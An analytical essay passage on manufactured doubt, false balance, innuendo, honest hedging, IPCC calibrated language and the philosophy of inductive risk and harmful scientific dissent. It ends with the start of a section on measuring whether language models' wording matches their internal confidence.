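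In the model, a group of scientists compares an established treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists know only that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random credence that it is better, and those who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients in each round. They then share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates their credence by Bayes' rule.

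Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers and a propagandist. The policymakers run no tests. They begin as sceptics, with credences below 50%, and learn from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results but forwards to the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

Chance alone produces plenty of results that a propagandist can use. If a treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will show fewer than five successes. Even with a hundred patients, about 13% will show fewer than fifty. These results are real, and the scientists who produced them did nothing wrong.

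Weatherall and colleagues found that under many conditions the scientists all become more than 99% confident that the new treatment is better, while the policymakers become nearly certain that it is worse. A rough calculation for one case shows how. Each success multiplies a policymaker's odds that the new treatment is better by about 1.22 (0.55 divided by 0.45), and each failure divides them by the same amount. A typical ten-patient study has one more success than failures, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The misleading studies average about three more failures than successes, so each divides the odds by about 1.8.

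If twenty scientists test the treatment, they will produce about five of these misleading studies in every round. If a policymaker listens to two of the scientists and to the propagandist, the scientists' reports would multiply her odds by about 1.5, and the propagandist's selection would divide them by roughly 20. On these figures, she would need to hear from at least sixteen of the twenty scientists for their honest reports to outweigh that selection.

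The propagandist does best when the real effect is small, the studies are small and the policymakers consult few scientists. Hiring more scientists doesn't necessarily help the policymakers, because if they still listen to the same number, the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to pass on. When Weatherall and colleagues gave the scientists 100 trials per round to share, policymakers ended up with more accurate beliefs if two scientists ran 50 trials each than if ten scientists ran 10 each.

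In another version of the model, the propagandist pays for his own studies and publishes only the unfavourable ones. Here too, he does best with many tiny studies, because a large one would probably give the right answer and leave him nothing to publish. But selective sharing is often more effective, cheaper and less risky, because independent scientists produce the misleading results for free and nobody can dismiss the results as industry research.

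Weatherall and colleagues describe their policymakers as rational, which is true only in a limited sense. The policymakers apply Bayes' rule correctly but treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. Someone who knew how he chose his results and how many studies existed would draw the opposite conclusion. If the new treatment succeeded only 45% of the time, about ten of the twenty studies would show fewer than five successes. Finding only five such studies is therefore evidence that the treatment works. The policymakers cannot work this out because nobody tells them how many studies there were. Readers of the CDC's page were in the same position when they saw its alarming figure about aluminium.

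The model shows that the method can work, but not how much it contributed to the slow response to smoking. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was already part of the culture and that tobacco companies gave politicians a great deal of money, so the response might have been slow even without the campaign. They still think their results and the historical record together give strong reason to believe the campaign was an important cause of the delay.

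They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. This journalist never gave policymakers more accurate beliefs than one who reported two results at random, and often gave them less accurate ones. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the favourable results were stronger on average, but much more slowly. This delay is a milder harm than the propagandist's, but probably a more common one.

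### Experiments on false balance

Experiments suggest that balanced reporting can mislead real readers too. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One article presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against it, one presented only the claims for it, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided.

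A similar experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), involved 320 undergraduates, about 80 of whom read the balanced article. Those students were less certain that vaccines are safe and less inclined to vaccinate any children they might have. Undergraduates' plans for future children are a poor guide to what parents do, but the result suggests that doubt about a fact can affect a decision.

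Dixon and Clarke's analysis suggested that the balanced article made readers less certain because it made them think experts disagreed. The analysis cannot show by itself which belief caused the other, since people who already distrust vaccines may also assume that experts disagree. Stronger support comes from an experiment that directly changed readers' beliefs about the experts. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people read that medical scientists agree vaccines are safe, and 43 people did not. Those who read about the consensus rated their belief in a link between vaccines and autism at 2.15 on average, compared with 3.07 for the others. The comparison group was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

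One remedy for false balance is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough. He showed 393 Americans a statement about economics and a table of how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. One statement was that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards; 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

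The comments made readers think there was less agreement than the table showed, even though the table was on the same screen. This happened mainly with the two statements that most of the economists supported; the comments made little difference on the two that divided the panel. People who had read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On one of Koehler's three measures of perceived agreement, in which participants predicted how twenty more economists would vote, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

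Koehler found a similar pattern with films. Participants saw how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and then estimated its overall score on a review website. If they also read extracts from the best and worst reviews, their estimates separated acclaimed films from mediocre ones less clearly. The effect was small in two of the three film studies, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly twice as large in the other, where participants had to rate each extract and so could not skip it. Koehler excluded people whose estimates barely separated the good films from the mediocre ones, even though this separation was the outcome he was measuring. But the exclusion would be more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

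Koehler suggests several reasons why the table was not enough. One is that people are poor at allowing for how someone chose an example. In an older experiment he describes, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard judged guards in general more harshly, even if they knew he was unusual. Two opposing comments may also lead readers to think of an issue as having two sides, and so to see opinion as closer to evenly split. Or seeing any disagreement may make people feel less sure. His experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

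The wider evidence on false balance is mixed. Koehler cites a study in which adding a dissenting expert's comment to a news article did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers, but adding contrary research findings did. In another study, reading two conflicting articles increased readers' uncertainty about one scientific controversy and reduced it about a different one. Koehler's own experiments measured what people thought about experts and were not designed to test what participants came to believe about carbon taxes.

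*Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports a similar effect with climate change, where false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, also from Northwestern University, reports that participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change after reading a statement that emphasised how widely experts agree. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since information about consensus can reduce the distortion without removing it.

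### Innuendo and corrections

Innuendo leaves readers to supply the claim themselves, whereas a balanced article shows them somebody making the opposing claim. *There was not, they did not*, a study of how people remember negative statements, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues tested the effect of innuendo in newspaper headlines. Some headlines made an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some asked whether it was true, and others denied it. People formed a worse impression of someone after reading a question or a denial than after reading a neutral headline.

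Accounts of the experiment agree that a question could do nearly as much harm as a direct accusation. *The Future of Action Video Games in Psychological Research and Application*, which uses Wegner's work to explain public attitudes to gaming, reports that innuendo was only slightly less effective when its source had a bad reputation.

Questions may have this effect because people assume that the person asking has a reason. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue that observers rely on the ordinary rules of conversation, so they infer that someone who asks a leading question already knows something, and they treat the question itself as evidence. This is often sensible, because people do not usually ask whether a stranger has links to the Mafia without some grounds. The inference is mistaken when the questioner has no grounds and is relying on the audience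 to assume them.

Wegner's experiment is only indirect evidence about lingering doubt, because readers knew nothing about Bob Talbert and so had no strong evidence of his innocence for the headline to undermine. Readers who knew about the ten studies would have evidence to weigh against a headline such as "Is tarvene really to blame?" Most readers would not know about them, so they would be in much the same position as the people who read about Talbert.

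A hint can also be harder to correct than a plain statement. Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for people's tendency to go on relying on information after learning it is false. Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza studied this with news stories about a burglary, with 357 participants in their first study. According to Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting*, one version named the homeowner's son as a suspect, while another mentioned only that he was paying off gambling debts. Rich and Zaragoza concluded that implied misinformation is "more difficult to eradicate than misinformation that is stated directly", as Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports.

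They attribute this to people holding more firmly to conclusions they reached themselves. A reader who works out that the son needed money, and therefore had a motive, has formed a theory of the crime. Being told that he is innocent contradicts the theory, but the son still had debts and the reader still doesn't know who did it.

This makes misrepresented uncertainty hard to correct. The leaflet that says "not all studies agree" about tarvene contains no false statement for a fact-checker to identify. A correction has to state the inference readers probably drew, explain why it is wrong, and supply the missing count of ten studies out of eleven. The correction is longer and less striking than the original sentence, and readers who never noticed drawing an inference may not see what it is about. Rich and Zaragoza did not test texts of this kind, so we have to judge how far their result applies,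 but hedged scientific claims are more like the gambling debts than the direct accusation.

The same reasoning may apply to the mould leaflet, which leaves readers to conclude for themselves that the solvent matters less. *Illusory implications* examines whether people draw such conclusions even from statements they meet only in passing. Psychologists already knew that repeating a statement makes it seem truer, probably because the statement becomes easier to process. But ease of processing cannot readily explain why reading one statement would make a different one seem less true. If that happens, people must be working out what the first statement implies.

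### Hedges and trust

Although small doubts can do this much damage, experiments suggest that scientists can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. In some of these experiments, van der Bles and colleagues gave people statistics with and without a statement of how uncertain they were. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) summarises this earlier research. In one example, people trusted an unemployment figure less after reading that there was "some uncertainty" around it and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. But the losses of trust in such experiments were small and came mostly from verbal expressions of uncertainty, while numerical ranges usually had little effect.

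The difference in effect between words and numbers is plausible. Readers can see from a range such as 1.5 to 2.5 how large the uncertainty is and which part of the claim it affects. If they read only that there is "some uncertainty", they have to guess, and they may guess too high. Trust in a source also differs from credence in a claim. A reader who sees a wide range should be less confident about the exact figure, but can reasonably think better of the people who published it. Stavrova and colleagues cite studies in which the public saw scientists who communicated uncertainty as less competent but more honest.

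Some hedges are also more persuasive than others. Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, asked 15 people to imagine buying a barbecue grill and to rate the persuasiveness of 26 versions of the sentence "This will be a great grill", each with a different hedge, on a seven-point scale. Hedges that implied a high likelihood scored about 5.0, compared with 4.4 for hedges that implied a low one. Hedges containing "I" or "me", such as "I'd guess", scored 4.9, compared with 4.5 for impersonal ones such as "may". A separate group of 21 people thought that speakers who used the more persuasive hedges sounded more confident, which is probably why those hedges were more persuasive.

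These were small groups judging an advertisement, although Oba and Berger report five further studies with the same conclusion. Their result may explain why some earlier studies found that hedges made a message less persuasive and others found no effect, since those studies often grouped words like "probably" and "possibly" together. It also suggests that the wording in the exaggerated tarvene leaflet, "some research suggests that tarvene may play a part", would especially weaken its claim, because the wording is impersonal and implies a low likelihood.

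In some cases, admitting doubt makes a speaker more persuasive. Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty*, by Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker, describes an experiment in which Uma Karmarkar gave people a favourable restaurant review. Readers who believed the reviewer was a professional critic liked the restaurant more when he said he was not completely confident in his opinion, while those who believed he was an amateur liked it more when he sounded certain. Tormala and Rucker think both combinations surprised readers and so made them pay closer attention to the reviewer's reasons.

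Closer attention makes a message more persuasive only if its reasons are good. The reviewer praised the food, the service and the atmosphere, so readers who looked more carefully found more to like. An expert who admits some doubt about tarvene and then describes the ten studies might benefit in the same way. The exaggerated leaflet expresses doubt but leaves out the studies, so careful readers would find little to persuade them. The experiment supports honest hedging by experts, at least when little is at stake, but it gives no reason to think vague doubt is harmless.

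Hedging may also make people less likely to share a finding, an effect that experiments on trust would not measure. Stavrova and colleagues collected more than two million posts about research findings from Twitter (now X) and used a language model to rate how uncertain each one sounded. People shared the more uncertain posts less often. The comparison accounted for differences between users, so the result can't be explained simply by cautious people having fewer followers. In a follow-up experiment, participants were also less willing to share posts that the researchers had made to sound more uncertain.

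This puts accurate writers at a disadvantage, because an honestly hedged finding may spread less widely than a confident opposing claim. It should also limit the spread of exaggerated doubt, since "more research is needed" is hardly more exciting than an honest hedge. Writers who overstate a rival explanation gain the most, because "mould explains most cases" sounds certain.

### How long the doubt lasts

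Most of these experiments measured a change in belief soon after people had read something. Koehler's participants answered questions about the economists with the comments still in front of them. Oba and Berger's participants rated each sentence as they read it. Dixon and Clarke compared people who had each read a single article, and found that the balanced version did more harm than an accurate one. Experiments like these can show that a text creates doubt that an accurate account would not, but not how long that doubt lasts in ordinary life, where people forget articles and read other ones.

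Rich and Zaragoza came closer to testing lasting doubt, because they looked at whether a belief survived a correction. A belief that survives a correction can still fade with time, however, and direct evidence over months is scarce. *Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013), a blog post about vaccine reporting, mentions a study in which reading a website still had effects five months later. A brief summary on a blog is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that the effects do not always disappear quickly.

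Doubt can also last without anyone remembering a particular text. In the model of selective sharing, the propagandist sends policymakers new results in every round, so their doubt doesn't depend on remembering the old ones. If he stopped, they would gradually learn the truth from any scientists still reporting results. The tobacco companies also supplied new reasons for doubt for decades. An experiment that shows people one article probably underestimates what a long campaign can do, and may overestimate the lasting effect of a single leaflet that nobody repeats.

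## How honest hedging differs from misrepresentation

Most findings are uncertain in some respect and readers need to know about it, so writers cannot prevent lingering doubt by leaving out every hedge. Honest and misleading hedges tend to use the same words. For example, "the evidence is mixed" is accurate about many foods and diseases but would be misleading about tarvene.

### Five tests

Five tests help to tell the two apart. They follow from the definition of the tactic and from the campaigns that used it. A hedge is honest to the extent that:

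1. it matches the evidence
2. it names the part of the claim that is uncertain
3. the writer holds rival claims to the same standard
4. the writer explains what would settle the matter
5. the wording changes when the evidence does

Only a mismatch between the stated doubt and the evidence is misrepresentation in itself. The other tests mainly help readers who cannot check the evidence. A reader who has never seen the tarvene studies can still notice that a leaflet's writer doesn't specify what is in doubt, or dismisses large studies of the solvent while accepting a small one of mould. A writer can also fail some of these tests innocently. For example, a varnish tin's label has no room to explain what further research might find.

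### An IPCC statement and a call for more research

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has an unusually detailed system for hedging, known as calibrated language. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave the panel's authors two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how strong the evidence is and how much agreement there is. It has no numerical meaning. The likelihood scale does, and authors use it when they can estimate a probability:

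| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for likelihood terms overlap, so a result with a 95% probability is both "very likely" and "likely". An author could therefore understate the finding by calling it "likely" and still be technically correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues guard against this by asking authors to choose the most informative wording. They also rule out using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows, and they let authors state findings as facts when the evidence is overwhelming.

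In the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues called it "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" and stated the uncertainty about the amount separately. Their best estimate was that people had warmed the planet's surface by 1.07 °C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. The whole range is well above zero, so readers can see that uncertainty about the amount is no reason to doubt that people caused the warming.

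Researchers held rival explanations to the same standard. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) explained that researchers attribute a change to a cause only if the observations match that cause's expected effect and do not fit other physically plausible explanations. Allan and colleagues gave figures for the alternatives in the same units as the human contribution. Natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes had probably changed the temperature by no more than 0.1 °C in either direction, and the climate's internal variability by no more than 0.2 °C.

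Readers can also see from the rule about alternatives that a natural explanation could overturn the conclusion if it fitted the observations equally well. Readers have more need to know what could change a conclusion when the question is still open. For example, Allan and colleagues had low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones, and cited limited data as an obstacle to detecting past trends. A reader can infer that longer and more consistent records would help, but it would have been better to say so.

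The IPCC's wording has also changed with the evidence. In 1990 the panel thought that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect from observations was "not likely for a decade or more", according to Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). In 1995 it said the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the successive reports, shows the panel moving to "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. The 2021 report remains the panel's latest full assessment of the physical science, and the IPCC (2026) sent a draft of the next one out for expert review this August.

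Calibrated language also has weaknesses. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that the IPCC has not updated its system since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. Readers therefore can't assume that "high confidence" means exactly the same thing in every chapter.

Even so, the IPCC's hedges are far more informative than the last line of the exaggerated tarvene leaflet, "The question needs more research." The question could be whether tarvene causes asthma, how often, or by what mechanism. The leaflet's author also doesn't name a result that would answer it, so the same line could appear after the first study or the fiftieth. IPCC authors have less freedom in how they hedge, because Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern and to explain why.

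A call for more research can easily pass the tests. The leaflet could have read: "Tarvene causes asthma. Researchers do not yet know how, and could learn more by comparing airway tissue from exposed and unexposed workers." This version includes the same unknowns but gives readers no reason to doubt what the studies have established.

### Hard cases

Suppose a journalist writes that "early research suggests tarvene may cause asthma" just after the first study comes out. She is hedging honestly, because early research is all there is. A second journalist who writes the same sentence with all eleven studies on his desk is misrepresenting the evidence. A third, who writes it after all eleven are out but has read only the first, is harder to judge. Readers will take her sentence as a description of all the research, so it misleads them as much as the second journalist's does. She is less to blame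 than he is, and she could have avoided the problem by writing that she had read only one early study.

A sincere contrarian has read the evidence and disagrees with most others who have. If a researcher believes that mould is the main cause of asthma among varnishers, he can say so honestly: "I think mould explains most of these cases, although ten of eleven studies point to tarvene and most of my colleagues disagree with me." Readers then learn both his own view and the state of the evidence. But if he writes that "the cause remains unknown", he presents his own doubt as if everyone shared it, which misleads readers even though he is sincere.

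Such doubt can do great harm. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg rejected the finding that HIV causes AIDS. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, thinks Duesberg's personal investment in his own theory helps explain why the dissent persisted. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, distrusted mainstream AIDS researchers and consulted dissenting scientists instead. Furman, in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of a 2018 book on scientific dissent, reports that this led to 330,000 avoidable deaths.

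A defence lawyer's job is to raise doubt, and she usually does it without misrepresenting anything. Jurors know whose side she is on, the prosecutor can answer her, and the judge explains the standard of proof. That standard is deliberately harder on the prosecution because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. These protections do not apply outside the courtroom. If the lawyer wins a case for a varnish maker and then writes in a newspaper that the verdict proves tarvene safe, she misrepresents a failure to prove harm to the court's standard as evidence of safety. The tobacco companies' advertisements had a similar fault because they treated newspaper readers as a jury but gave them only the defence's case.

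The effect of leaving out a study's caveats depends on which claim they limited. Leaving out Enstrom and Kabat's remark that a small effect remained possible would make their weak null result on passive smoking look like proof of safety. Leaving out a caveat about the size of tarvene's effect would instead make the danger look better measured than it is. This is also a misrepresentation, but it doesn't leave readers doubting a well-supported claim.

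A summary can also mislead by keeping the caveat and dropping the finding. In their IPCC report, Allan and colleagues had low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones, but high confidence that climate change makes the rain from such storms heavier. A summary that included only the first point would be accurate, but readers might conclude that scientists know little about storms and warming. Summaries have to omit most of their source, so a sensible rule is to keep whatever would change the reader's conclusion.

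Some dissenters turn out to be right, which makes people reluctant to criticise dissent at all. A popular example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1984 they reported finding the bacteria in almost all the ulcer patients they examined, and concluded that the bacteria "may be an important factor" in the disease. Their idea was unpopular, but they claimed no more than their evidence supported. The tests would not have counted against them, because a dissenter's wording can match the evidence even when most experts disagree with the conclusion.

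A claim can turn out to be true and still have been overconfident when it was made. Miller argues that Copernicus guessed correctly that the Earth moves around the sun but did not know it. Other parts of his theory were wrong, and he could not explain why the stars showed no parallax, the small apparent shift that the Earth's motion should have caused. Calling the matter settled would have overstated his case, even though later astronomers proved him right on the main point. Miller adds that the consensus of the time did not rest on knowledge either, because the Church blocked people from exploring alternatives.

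### Whether misrepresentation requires intent

Some definitions of manufactured doubt, such as Goldberg and Vandenberg's, require a purpose to mislead. Miller reports that Oreskes has defended a related view, that dissent is inappropriate if the scientists act in bad faith and they or their sponsors stand to lose money when others accept the consensus.

This view accounts for the difference between a campaign and a mistake. Panzer's memo is damning because it shows that the tobacco industry created doubt on purpose. Intent also helps predict what someone will do next. A person who misread a study will probably accept a correction, but one who wants to confuse readers will look for another source of doubt.

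But motives are hard to establish and often mixed. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, discuss how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC. One objection is that the institute wanted a particular answer, but Biddle and Leuschner reply that ordinary scientists often do too, because an accepted theory tells them how an experiment should turn out. Another is that the offer served a political and economic agenda, but the desire for money or fame can be useful in science, for example by encouraging researchers to try different approaches to a problem.

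Biddle and Leuschner find it more plausible that dissent is harmful when someone has no interest in the truth, because then nothing stops them from skewing their methods towards the answer they want. They still consider this a poor test for harmful dissent, because it is very hard to show that a scientist has no interest in the truth, and the test would not apply to climate sceptics who believe what they say.

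On the other main view, people are responsible for negligence or for the foreseeable effects of what they write. A health agency that publishes a misleading page without consulting its own experts is negligent, whatever its staff intended. One reason to hold this view is that readers end up with the same false doubt whether the writer was scheming or careless. The view also covers journalists who give a fringe position equal time because they sincerely want to be fair.

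Writers should be responsible for foreseeable misunderstandings only if their text misstates the uncertainty or omits something that could easily have prevented them. For example, one extra sentence might have prevented much of the confusion about processed meat and cigarettes. Climate researchers who publish a wide range for future warming can foresee that somebody will use it to claim that nothing is certain. They shouldn't have to hide the range, and it would be a misrepresentation if they did.

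Both views are more convincing if we separate what is wrong with a text from how much to blame its author. Readers can judge the wording against the evidence without knowing the author's motives, so the definition also works for a language model whose intentions are unclear. Intent and negligence matter when deciding how to respond, because a careless writer needs a correction, while a deliberate campaign may justify a lawsuit.

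People can sometimes infer intent from how a writer responds to criticism. An editor who prints a misleading figure once may not have understood it, but he no longer has that excuse if he prints it again after the researcher has explained the error. According to Miller, the philosopher Helen Longino similarly treats dissent as inappropriate when the dissenters fail to take criticism into account. Her proposal is hard to apply because somebody has to decide whether the dissenters have ignored an objection or answered it, and the two sides will often disagree.

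### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers explain honest disagreements about the standard of proof with the idea of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner gave the standard argument in 1953. No hypothesis is ever completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength of evidence required should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, a company should be much surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

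How confident a person should be that tarvene causes asthma before restricting it depends on the loss from each possible mistake. Restricting tarvene causes a loss *A* if it is harmless, and failing to restrict it causes a loss *B* if it causes asthma. If a person's credence that it causes asthma is *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *A* from restricting it and *p* × *B* from leaving it alone. Restricting it is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*).

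Suppose a workshop owner thinks that failing to protect her staff would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. Her threshold for restricting a solvent is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A varnish maker who thinks the unnecessary restriction would be nine times as bad has a threshold of 90%. If both think there is a 60% chance that the solvent is harmful, she will restrict it and he won't. He can honestly say that the evidence does not meet his standard, provided he states that standard.

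The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability must still decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Heather Douglas later showed that such decisions occur throughout a study. For example, if a pathologist counts doubtful tissue samples as cancerous, the study is more likely to find harm but also to raise a false alarm. Jeffrey's advice is still useful to writers, because readers can apply their own standard to a probability more easily than to a verdict.

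Inductive risk complicates the test about rival claims, because a fair standard can be stricter on one side. Criminal courts use such a standard, as do drug regulators who make companies show that a new medicine is safe. A writer who uses one should openly justify it by the consequences of error, and should give the same kind of evidence the same weight on both sides. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism does neither.

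Bias can also enter through a study's design. Biddle and Leuschner describe research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry's researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, so it was unlikely to show harm.

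The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues that the choice of rat broke an established rule of toxicology, which is that researchers should use animals that respond to the kind of substance under test. Biddle and Leuschner adopt this argument as a reply to the claim that the choice could be defended as a value judgement, since it reduced the risk of a false alarm but increased the risk of missing a real danger. Shared rules let scientists judge how reliable a result is without knowing the people who produced it, and someone who quietly breaks those rules takes advantage of other scientists' trust.

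Miller agrees that conventions matter but thinks some of them deserve criticism. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant only if it would have less than a 5% chance of occurring without a real effect. When they apply this convention to test a chemical for harm, they in effect presume the chemical is safe until they have strong evidence otherwise. Miller thinks researchers could reasonably raise the limit to 7%, or even presume that the chemical is dangerous. They could not reasonably set the limit at 45%, because the results would then be little better than chance.

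A standard of evidence also has to leave both answers possible. In an example Miller cites, an industry researcher fed ladybirds genetically modified corn in 2001, and nearly all were dead after eight days. In a later experiment he stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. A demand for proof that vaccines have exactly zero effect on autism has the same fault. Readers can reasonably suspect someone who calls for stronger evidence but sets a standard that no evidence could meet.

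### The dispute over harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner went further and looked for criteria to identify dissent that holds back science. Their main example is the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that shows Northern Hemisphere temperatures over several centuries, with a steep recent rise. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick argued that the shape resulted from bad data and a questionable statistical method. Biddle and Leuschner report that climate scientists soon found serious errors in this critique, but politicians went on using it. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired a committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Mann demanding details of his funding, data and computer code, and Mann called writing the reply a "major time sink".

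Biddle and Leuschner consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful to knowledge if four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

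In the case of tobacco, wrongly rejecting the link with cancer would kill smokers, while wrongly accepting it would hurt the companies most. Biddle and Leuschner include consequences outside science because these explain why bad research gets so much attention. Physicists could ignore a poor attack on Einstein's theory that simultaneity is relative, because no industry would promote it and no politician would demand the physicists' emails.

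de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, the 2018 book that Furman reviewed, argue that criteria of this kind are unreliable. As Miller explains their argument, people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or who question childhood vaccines threaten the profits of drug companies, so their dissent does not protect producers at the public's expense. Even climate dissent is ambiguous, because it helps oil companies but hurts companies that sell alternative energy. Biddle and Leuschner never claimed that their conditions would cover every case, so these examples don't refute them. But criteria that miss two of the best-known cases are not much help in practice.

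The objection about scientific standards is more serious. The two sides in a dispute often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, as when one group treats a pattern as a real signal and another dismisses it as noise. In the hockey stick dispute, the US National Research Council advised in 2006 against a statistical method that Mann's team had used, although it found that the method made little difference to the overall result. The critics had therefore found a real flaw but greatly overstated its consequences. If journals had excluded their work as harmful dissent, they would have lost the valid point too.

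Financial interests are no more reliable as a criterion. Furman notes that Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and that Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy technology. A rule against dissenters with money at stake would be unfair unless it also applied to Offit and Pachauri.

Attempts to stop harmful dissent can also suppress useful criticism. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel describes the response when he accused anti-smoking groups of exaggerating the evidence on secondhand smoke. He had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities and was worried about the movement's credibility. Other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, and the organisers of an email discussion list expelled him. This is his own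 account, but it shows why *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". The tobacco industry's history had made his accusers quick to suspect anyone who raised doubts.

Miller tries to repair Biddle and Leuschner's criteria. On his account, dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or relies on standards of evidence outside a workable range. If the two sides disagree about the risks themselves, as when HIV deniers claim that the drugs cause the illness, Miller would rely on the consensus, provided that knowledge is the best explanation for it. Signs of this are that researchers use their terms in the same way, several kinds of evidence agree, and people with different backgrounds and interests have reached the same conclusion.

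These signs are useful, and they lead to the right conclusion about HIV. But "unfair" and "illegitimate" are at least as open to argument as "violates established standards", and Miller leaves their meaning to political debate. His criteria could help a minister choose which scientists to believe, but they are too vague to justify silencing anyone.

*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) offers a simpler diagnosis, that skewed research does harm when somebody spreads it effectively. Political agendas and severe consequences make this more likely but are not essential. On this account, the useful question about McIntyre and McKitrick's critique is how a flawed paper reached Congress so easily.

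Inductive risk also applies to these criteria. A reader who wrongly decides that a hedge is misleading does little harm, because the writer can explain it, but if a journal or discussion group wrongly excludes a critic, its members may never hear a valid objection. People therefore need much stronger evidence to exclude someone than to criticise a sentence. De Melo-Martín and Intemann are right that no list of criteria is reliable enough to justify excluding someone, but the same criteria can still justify asking a writer to explain the evidence more clearly.

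De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather concentrate on trust. Furman summarises their argument that the public can tolerate a good deal of bad dissent as long as it trusts mainstream scientists, and that Duesberg's views would not have mattered if Mbeki had trusted those scientists. Expert committees could also publish their disagreements. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses minority reports, in which dissenting committee members set out their reasons, much as dissenting judges do. A minority report should state how many members signed it and which finding they dispute. Even then, Koehler's experiments suggest that some readers will overestimate the disagreement.

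## When a language model misstates uncertainty

Investigators can sometimes learn from a memo what a company's staff really thought. With a language model, researchers can instead ask the same question many times and estimate the model's internal confidence from how much the answers vary. They can then compare that estimate with how certain the model's wording sounds.

### One question answered ten times

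A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether tarvene causes asthma, and it answers "yes" seven times and "no" three times. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's internal confidence in an answer by how rarely its other answers contradict it. Six of the other nine answers agree with each "yes", so the internal confidence in "yes" is about 67%. Only two of the other nine agree with each "no", which gives about 22%. The figures don't add up to 100% because no answer counts as support for itself.

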